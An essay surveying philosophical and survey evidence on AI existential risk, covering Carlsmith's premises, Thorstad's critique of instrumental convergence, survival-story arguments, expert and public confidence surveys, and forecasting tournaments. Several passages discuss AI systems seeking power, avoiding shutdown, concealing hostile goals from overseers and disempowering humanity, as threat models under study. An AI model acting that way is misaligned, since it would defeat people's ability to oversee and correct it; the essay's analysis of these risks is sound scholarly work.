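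Soares and Kokotajlo also doubted the method of dividing a single event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. When each stage gets a moderate probability, the product shrinks quickly. Six stages at 80% each come to only 26%. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, but it is hard to imagine that they have. If misaligned systems are already seeking power, many precautions have failed, and Disempowerment may then be much more likely than it seems now. Kokotajlo's own six answers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

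### Where each group leaves its own ground

Carlsmith's premises draw on different kinds of knowledge. The Possibility premise depends mostly on how AI systems work and how fast they are improving. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises as claims about AI systems, includes the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A machine-learning researcher is better placed than a philosopher to judge that. The Incentives premise depends on what companies and governments will want.

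Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking are partly technical and partly philosophical, since assessing them requires knowing what training does to a system and reasoning about what it is to have a goal and what follows from having one. Disempowerment depends on computer security, military power and how well institutions respond to emergencies, among other things that neither group usually studies. Catastrophe is largely a question about value, and some of the reviewers disagreed about it for reasons that technical expertise could not settle. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the values of uncorrected AI systems might turn out better than ours. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures humanity ought to have handed over power anyway. Thorstad lists other ways to deny the premise, such as the view that creating more happy people does not make the world better,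 so a future without them would be no loss.

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who went on to claim that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and trespassers lack at least one of these.

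Trespassing is easy to spot when a chemist prescribes vitamins, but harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer. "What is your p(doom)?" is a clear example. To answer it, an AI researcher must also judge questions of politics and value, and a philosopher must forecast engineering. In the reviews, the philosopher Wallace gave a low total mainly because of his estimate of what engineers would achieve by 2070. Soares's career in AI safety does not make him an authority on governments, yet his high total depended heavily on his expectation that civilisation would respond incompetently.

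None of this shows that their answers are wrong. Ballantyne's claim is that when you notice that you are trespassing, you have a reason to be less confident, because you have learned something about how you formed your opinion. Three excuses might remove that reason, and he thinks people can rarely use any of them:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is what an AI researcher assumes who dismisses all philosophical work on AI risk as armchair speculation. Ballantyne accepts the excuse for ignoring astrology, but warns that outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless.
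- Your own field's evidence settles the matter. A philosopher with a proof that superintelligence was impossible could ignore the engineers. If anyone had such a proof, though, it would be odd that the debate still continues.
- Your skills carry over. Philosophers may feel that they can analyse an argument on any subject, and computer scientists may feel that philosophy only takes clear thinking. Ballantyne cites psychological research suggesting that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people whose skills have failed to transfer often believe otherwise.

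The last excuse also covers only half of what expertise requires, because a philosopher who is excellent at finding gaps in arguments about AI still needs the evidence about AI. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think outsiders can defend themselves by pointing to their skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously.

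Carlsmith's format makes that kind of deference fairly easy to try out. If Wallace had kept his other answers but accepted the technical reviewers' median for Possibility, about 87%, his overall estimate would have risen from 2% to about 15%. Thorstad could have accepted the same median and stayed far below one in a million, because his doubts lie in premises that depend only partly on technical knowledge. Philosophers who are equally skeptical overall may therefore have very different reasons to listen to engineers.

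Ballantyne advises experts either to acquire the missing expertise or to answer only the part of a question that belongs to their field. He allows them to make conditional claims, of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows". A philosopher could keep to claims about what an AI with certain goals would have reason to do, and leave others to find out whether any AI will have those goals. But assessing AI risk also requires premises that connect the theory of goals with the facts about trained systems. These premises belong to no single field, and recent philosophical work is most divided over them.

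### Thorstad against the argument from power-seeking

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, objects mainly to the idea of instrumental convergence. The idea is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek it. His 2026 paper argues that people run together three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
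- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The usefulness of power therefore doesn't show that an AI would sacrifice everything else to get it. Only the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit is strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity.

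Defenders of the argument can reply that AI systems may not share the scruples that keep people from robbing banks. Thorstad answers that this would take a very severe kind of misalignment. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the ordinary sense but would threaten no one. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, an AI must care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that the harm to humanity hardly counts.

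Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad thinks such cases are nowhere near as severe as arguments for AI risk require, and that many involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand instructions much better. To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

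This exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can say what is wrong with the plan, while the worry is about what a much more capable system would do. Thorstad himself grants, when discussing how hard it is to detect bad goals, that an AI hoping to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us. But his general point about severity doesn't depend on the exchange and is harder to answer.

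Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns reward functions, the rules that score how well an AI is doing. Roughly, it shows that under most reward functions an agent does better by keeping its options open, and being shut down closes off options. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had already challenged results of this kind, and the 2026 paper argues that the theorem does not establish catastrophic goal pursuit either. An agent could prefer to keep its own options open without being willing to take away everyone else's.

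Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim they need. That doesn't by itself justify an estimate as low as the 0.1% he gave Alignment difficulty as a reviewer, because a claim can lack a good argument and still be fairly likely. Someone who starts out thinking that an AI takeover is a bizarre idea will put its probability close to zero when an argument for it fails, but someone who starts out thinking that anything much more capable than people is dangerous until shown otherwise may still be quite worried.

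### Survival stories and popular objections

Three other philosophers put the burden of proof on the optimists. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one of these must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen. It also gives each of them a problem to overcome:

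- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. But progress has been fast, a great deal of talent and money is going into more, and an AI of only human-level ability might already be dangerous.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, while each country and company had a reason to continue.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. But they may compete with people for scarce resources and resist human plans to control them.
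- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safeguards have to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier routes have failed. Someone who gives each route a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% probability of destruction. A pessimist who gives each one 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each one 90% gets 0.01%. So people whose estimates of the chance of failure differ by only a factor of nine on each route can reach probabilities of destruction that differ by a factor of 6,561.

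Cappelen and colleagues present these as worked examples, not as their own estimates, but they do argue that the probability of destruction is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the probability of destruction below 5% then requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will succeed, which they consider hard to justify given the problems they have raised.

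The arithmetic is right, but it will only persuade people who accept the 80% limit. Someone who is 96% sure that AI will never become powerful enough can keep their estimate under 5% without having any opinion about alignment. And Thorstad could reply that 75% confidence is modest, since he thinks the case for severe misalignment is weak. Counting routes to survival is a useful way to make optimists explain their reasoning, but it doesn't settle which side has the burden of proof.

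The figures are also not comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while he stopped at 2070. They count near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which AI systems hold political power and leave people much freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith might well count that future as disempowerment.

Philosophers have paid less attention to the objections that come up most often in public. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), Swoboda and co-authors say that skepticism about the risk has had little rigorous academic treatment despite the media coverage. They reconstruct and assess three arguments: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction distracts people from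 AI's present harms, is about what deserves attention, and it could be correct whether the probability of catastrophe was 0.1% or 50%. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster, bears directly on that probability. It belongs with Carlsmith's premise of Disempowerment and resembles the engineer's reason for optimism.

### How the two disputes differ

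Lasting disagreement is common in philosophy. David Chalmers has argued that philosophers have not converged on the big questions of their subject as scientists have on many of theirs, and the PhilPapers surveys support this. No broad theory of ethics, for instance, has majority support in those surveys. Philosophers are therefore used to capable colleagues holding the opposite view on questions such as free will. AI researchers, by contrast, can often settle a disagreement in their field by building a system and measuring how well it performs.

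Technical people were divided over AI risk long before philosophers had written much about it, so the philosophical nature of the dispute probably doesn't explain why it has lasted. Müller and Bostrom recount that in the early 1970s Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". Like philosophers, these scientists lacked decisive evidence.

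This dispute is partly a forecast, so events can settle some of it, unlike the dispute about free will. By 2070 it will be clear whether Wallace was right to doubt that people could build the relevant systems by then. All the reviews except Levinstein's appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so some of the reviewers may already have changed their answers to Possibility. Observers can also learn a good deal about Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking by watching how more capable systems behave, well before any disaster.

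The overall estimates are much harder to test. Suppose you are evenly divided between Wallace's 2% and Levinstein's 12%, and humanity reaches 2070 unharmed. Wallace gave that outcome a 98% chance and Levinstein 88%, so by Bayes' rule your confidence in Wallace's figure should rise only from 50% to about 53%. The same outcome would better distinguish Wallace's estimate from that of Soares, who gave survival at most a 23% chance. Starting again from 50%, your confidence in Wallace's figure would rise to at least 81%.

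No event could settle the Catastrophe premise. If AI systems took power from humanity by 2070, that would confirm the Disempowerment premise, but Tarsney could still ask whether people should have handed over that power willingly.

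## Whether people further from the field are more confident

Ballantyne thinks that experts who stray outside their own field have a reason to become less confident. A common complaint about the AI debate is that non-specialists are instead more confident than specialists, with pundits certain that AI is harmless or that it will kill everyone, while researchers hesitate. This sounds plausible, but the evidence needed to test it depends on whether "more confident" refers to extremity, precision or resilience.

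If "more confident" refers to extremity, non-specialists' credences should be closer to 0 or 1, which a survey could check by asking both groups the same question. If it refers to precision, non-specialists should give a single figure where specialists give a range or decline to answer, so the survey would have to allow ranges and "don't know". If it refers to resilience, non-specialists should change their credences less when they learn something new, and testing this would require showing both groups some evidence and asking them again. Non-specialists could easily be more confident on one of these tests and less confident on another.

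There seems to be no survey that measures all three in both specialists and non-specialists. The available evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, most of which had no questions about extinction.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed a well-known theory about distance and confidence from his research on nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) says it is an oversimplification to think that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it.

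In the pattern he describes, the people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who test guidance systems, are fairly uncertain about it because they know what the tests leave out. People who are committed to the technology but only use the engineers' results are the most certain. Outsiders who oppose the technology, or who are committed to a rival one, are the most uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the engineers' work, the committed users form a dip between the engineers and the opponents, which is the "trough".

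One of the opponents was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from a reading group, says that he made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his campaign and was among those who wanted to spend more on bombers. He was further from the engineers than the missiles' military supporters were, but less certain that the missiles would hit their targets. The trough therefore supports only part of the claim about non-specialists, because confidence rises with distance up to the committed users and then falls.

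Another objection in the blog post is that the graph's horizontal axis mixes distance from the laboratory with politics. Goldwater differed from the missiles' supporters in both, and politics may explain most of his doubt. Myanna Lahsen found further problems when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. Several groups contributed to each model, so it was hard to separate producers from users, and some users were better than the modellers at identifying a model's shortcomings. The same complication arises in AI, where a researcher who trains language models produces knowledge about what they can do but may know about the arguments that AI could cause extinction only from the newspapers.

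A more basic problem is that MacKenzie's graph measures trust in a technology, not confidence in your own opinion. Goldwater could have been completely sure that the missiles would miss. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little trust in its makers' claims, which puts him at the uncertain end of the graph, but he may be certain that AI will never threaten humanity. We can reasonably use the trough to predict who believes that AI products will work as advertised, but not whose p(doom) will be extreme.

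O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie in their London survey and conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their main evidence is the variety of researchers' hopes and fears, but this doesn't show that individual researchers are uncertain, since half of them could be sure of disaster and the other half sure of safety. On one directly comparable question, about the data companies use to train AI, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers.

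### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

Specialists also differ in how familiar they are with AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI specialists how well they knew the main ideas of safety research and what they thought of the danger. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111.

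These respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the cluster that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk was generally overstated. People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

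The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures total 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Many of these specialists knew little about safety research. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The claim in the paper's abstract that only 21% had heard of it doesn't match the detailed results.) People who knew the idea less well were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

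Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. The data are compatible with that, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated is −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some people may also have read about safety because they were already worried. And safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, made up about 9% of the sample. Including a few of them would produce a correlation even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else. Apparently only seven of them rated the statements, since their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, such as 13/7 and 30/7.

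Even if unfamiliarity does reduce concern, people can be unconcerned without being confident. Field does not report asking respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe was or how sure they were of their answers. One person might call the risks overstated because she puts them at 10% and keeps hearing 90%. Another might say so because he puts them at one in a million. A third might say so without ever having thought about the subject, and would soon change his mind. All three would look equally unconcerned in the results, though their probability estimates differ greatly in how extreme they are or how easily they would change.

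Part of the survey came close to testing resilience. Respondents read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. The passages included a warning from Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and a magazine article about misuse that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read, and Field takes this as a sign that their worldviews are robust. But supporting the claim about distance would require showing that the people who knew least about safety research changed their opinions less than those who knew most, and Field only compared the passages with each other.

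The survey also shows that "further from the field" can mean further from safety research or further from machine-learning engineering. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence and a safety researcher who is unsure about the statistics of machine learning could each call the other an outsider.

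### How sure risk researchers say they are

People who study AI risk professionally have rated their own confidence as low. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers who were sent a survey answered it, and the results were published the following year. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several explanations: a single hostile superintelligence, a group of AI systems that sought influence, AI systems that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people really cared about, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

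The researchers then rated their confidence in these estimates from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be of the probabilities for a fair die). The median was 2. A fair die's one-in-six probability isn't extreme but is hard to shift, so the question is more about how firmly the researchers held their estimates than how extreme those estimates were.

Of these researchers, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, which also suggests that their estimates have limited resilience. They disagreed a great deal with one another. The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more.

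The survey is good evidence that risk researchers were unsure *how* an AI catastrophe would happen. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were sure one would happen, since they answered every question on the assumption that one had. A doctor can be certain that a patient is dying without knowing which disease is responsible. The survey also didn't include non-specialists, who might have rated their confidence even lower.

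### Ambivalent scientists and an unsure public

Most of the evidence comparing specialists with the public concerns AI's more ordinary effects. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked American researchers who had published on AI to rate how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, such as strengthening the economy, improving people's health, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers, on a scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". Bao grouped people with similar patterns of answers and compared the researchers with 2,700 American adults who had answered the same questions in early 2020.

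Bao and two colleagues later published a version of this analysis with different group sizes. O’Donovan and colleagues report its results:

| Group | View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | high benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
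| Indifferent | low risks and benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

People in the "ambivalent" group in the top row can be sure of their views. A researcher who is certain that AI will both enrich the country and put millions out of work belongs in that group, so the row is not evidence that scientists are less sure than the public. The people who gave middling answers are in the ambiguous group, which is much larger among the public. If anything, the scientists were further from the middle of the scale.

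However, the group sizes depend on the statistical model. In Bao's dissertation, only 9% of the scientists were in the group that leaned towards ambiguous answers, compared with 28.8% in the published version. The scientists and the public gave nearly identical average ratings for the risks, never more than 0.3 points apart on the seven-point scale. They differed mainly over the benefits, which the scientists rated higher on average for every item. The scientists answered two years later than the public.

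PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a similar contrast in another study. Researchers rated some imagined uses of AI as very good and others as very bad, while members of the public expressed about the same general concern over nearly all of them. These are judgements of value rather than probability, but here too the public's opinions were no more extreme than the researchers'.

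Willingness to say "not sure" is a more direct sign of uncertainty. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2025) compared American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them, 24% expected it to benefit them and about a third weren't sure. Among the experts, 15% expected harm and 76% expected to benefit, leaving about 9% who gave neither answer. Pew cautions that its expert results represent only the experts who took part. Even so, the difference is large, and it is the opposite of what the complaint about non-specialists predicts.

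People who say "not sure" haven't committed to an answer, so the result is relevant to precision. It provides little evidence about resilience, because people may answer Pew's question with "not sure" whether they have weighed the evidence or never considered it. An expert could also be quite sure that AI will improve her own life but have no firm view about extinction.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

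The audience poll at Harvard in March 2026 is unusual because it recorded both non-specialists' views on AI existential risk and their confidence. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped analyse the effect of his own talk.

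Before the event, the 89 audience members who completed both polls rated their confidence at 2.72 on average, on a scale from 1 (a "pure guess") to 5 (a "firm, unchangeable view"). Only 17% described themselves as very or completely confident.

After the event, the median estimate of the risk had risen from about 50% to about 70%, and newcomers had moved the most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
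|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The familiarity groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' credences appear to have been the least resilient. This again contradicts the idea that people further from the field hold their opinions more firmly. But most of the arguments were probably new to the newcomers, while the experts had already taken them into account, so the experts' smaller shifts don't show unusual firmness.

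The sample of experts is also too small to show much. If each of the ten had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who knew a great deal, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that none of them moved up.

The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, compared with an average of about 0.2 for everyone else. About an hour with one speaker and a moderator was enough to make people with little background change their estimates and feel noticeably surer of them. This resembles the trough in that the newcomers had learned the conclusions of an argument without doing the research behind it. But they may just have been catching up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* doesn't give starting levels of confidence for each familiarity group, so the newcomers may still have been less confident than the experts at the end.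 Nobody asked them again a month later, when the effect might have worn off.

### Overconfidence in general

Psychologists have found signs in other areas that the people who know least overrate themselves. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic believed they had done better than average. People often cite this finding, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, against confident amateurs.

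Critics have argued that statistical effects alone can produce much of the pattern. Suppose all students guess that they did better than 65% of the others. The bottom quarter, who on average beat about 12%, will overrate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, who beat about 88%, will underrate themselves by more than 20. The graph will look as if incompetence causes overconfidence, though the weak students were no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones. Random error in the test scores adds to the illusion, because some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck.

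Nicholas Light and colleagues (2022) looked at topics on which scientists largely agree, including vaccines and genetically modified food. They found that the people most opposed to the consensus tended to score lowest on factual knowledge while rating their own understanding highest.

Neither result transfers easily to AI risk. A grammar test has an answer key, so a researcher can compare what students think they know with what they actually know. Light and colleagues studied opposition to scientific consensus, and AI specialists have no consensus about the chance of extinction. If a taxi driver says 1% and a novelist says 60%, each agrees with some specialists and disagrees with others. Thinking you understand a subject well is also different from having an extreme credence about it, since someone could overrate her knowledge of AI and still put the chance of disaster at 50%.

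### Extreme estimates from specialists

Some of the most extreme estimates come from people who have spent years on the subject. Yampolskiy and Soares, who both work on AI safety, give very high probabilities. By contrast, Field says LeCun believes the probability is effectively zero, and the anonymous computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report was almost as dismissive.

These examples show that closeness to the subject doesn't always make people cautious, though they don't establish that specialists are more extreme on average. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people may go into safety research because they are already certain, and may also become certain by working in it.

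The averages don't follow a simple pattern either. AI safety leaders had a median of 25% in 2026, while AI researchers in general, who are on average further from safety research, had a median of 5% in 2023, which fits the claim because 5% is closer to zero. But the Harvard audience was further away still, and its median before the talk was around 50%, which is about as far from certainty as possible. The comparison is rough because the questions and the ways of finding respondents differed.

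For philosophers there is even less to go on, because there seems to be no survey of how confident they are about AI risk.

### What would test the claim

The broad claim that people further from the field are more confident has little support. The public is less willing than specialists to commit to an answer about AI's everyday effects, and the people at Harvard who were least familiar with the subject changed their estimates of existential risk the most. The narrower claim that a little exposure can quickly make newcomers feel surer has some support, but it comes from 15 people at a single event.

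A better survey would ask random samples of machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, philosophers and the public the same question, with a fixed outcome and deadline. It would test their knowledge of machine learning and of the arguments about risk separately, since people can know one well without knowing the other. It would also ask whether they work for an AI company, invest in one or campaign against one. Analysts could then separate the effects of distance and commitment, which the certainty trough combines.

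Each person would give a best estimate, to measure extremity, and the lowest and highest figures they would consider reasonable, to give some indication of precision. To measure resilience, everyone would see the same piece of evidence and answer again immediately and some months later. The evidence would have to be new to all of them, such as the results of an unpublished experiment on how AI systems behave. Otherwise the specialists would seem resilient only because they had heard it before.

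The analysis should compare changes in odds instead of percentage points. Moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does moving from 50% to 67%. The second change is 17 times as large in percentage points, so anyone who started near zero would look stubborn even if they responded just as strongly to the evidence. People who answered exactly 0% or 100% would need a follow-up question, because some would mean "very unlikely" or "almost certain". The others would be the most confident people in the survey, regardless of occupation.

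## Why the gap survives discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, has twice tested whether discussion brings people's estimates of AI risk together, and the estimates barely moved either time. In 2022 it put 169 people through a four-month tournament, and in 2023 it gave 22 people who sharply disagreed two months to work out why. If people disagreed because neither side had properly heard the other's case, their estimates should have come together after that much discussion.

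### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who often worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

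Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage they could also read what other teams had written. The organisers offered prizes for good written explanations as well as for accuracy. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions were most accurate scored highest.

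In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included cases where fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
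| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was smaller for later deadlines, at about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for extinction by 2100.

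Different expectations about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

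The gap may have survived because the discussion was poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the usual hype. His main success was with a participant who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of cause and effect, the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. Other participants may have kept objections that could have been answered as easily, because nobody had time to find them.

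Another explanation, from Karger and colleagues, is confirmation bias. Ideal reasoners should have changed their views as they learned from one another's evidence, but people who look mainly for evidence that they are right would not, especially about distant dates, when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were. But the difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts can be explained without bias, since anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century.

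### The collaboration of 2023

The institute ran its follow-up in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

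The organisers asked the skeptics to read material on AI risk, including *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. Most of the skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants kept arguing in an online forum between calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

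Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start and again at the end:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

In odds, the gap between the two medians shrank from a factor of about 333 to about 208. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

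The project counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as "existential catastrophe", but not permanent disempowerment. One concerned participant moved some probability from that category to "AI takeover", which the project treated separately. The figures may therefore understate how much existential risk from AI, in the broader sense, both groups saw. But the strict definition doesn't explain the gap between them. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics.

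At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave much the same list when they described what skeptics thought. Skeptics could likewise explain the concerned participants' arguments that AI was improving fast, that alignment was technically difficult and that companies had reasons to hurry. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

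That seems right, but listing an argument takes less understanding than seeing why a sensible person finds it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In a harder test, outside judges would have guessed which summaries came from people who believed them. The teaching was also lopsided, since only the skeptics got the extra reading and the sessions with specialists. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern would change skeptics' minds than of whether the skeptics' case would change the minds of concerned participants.

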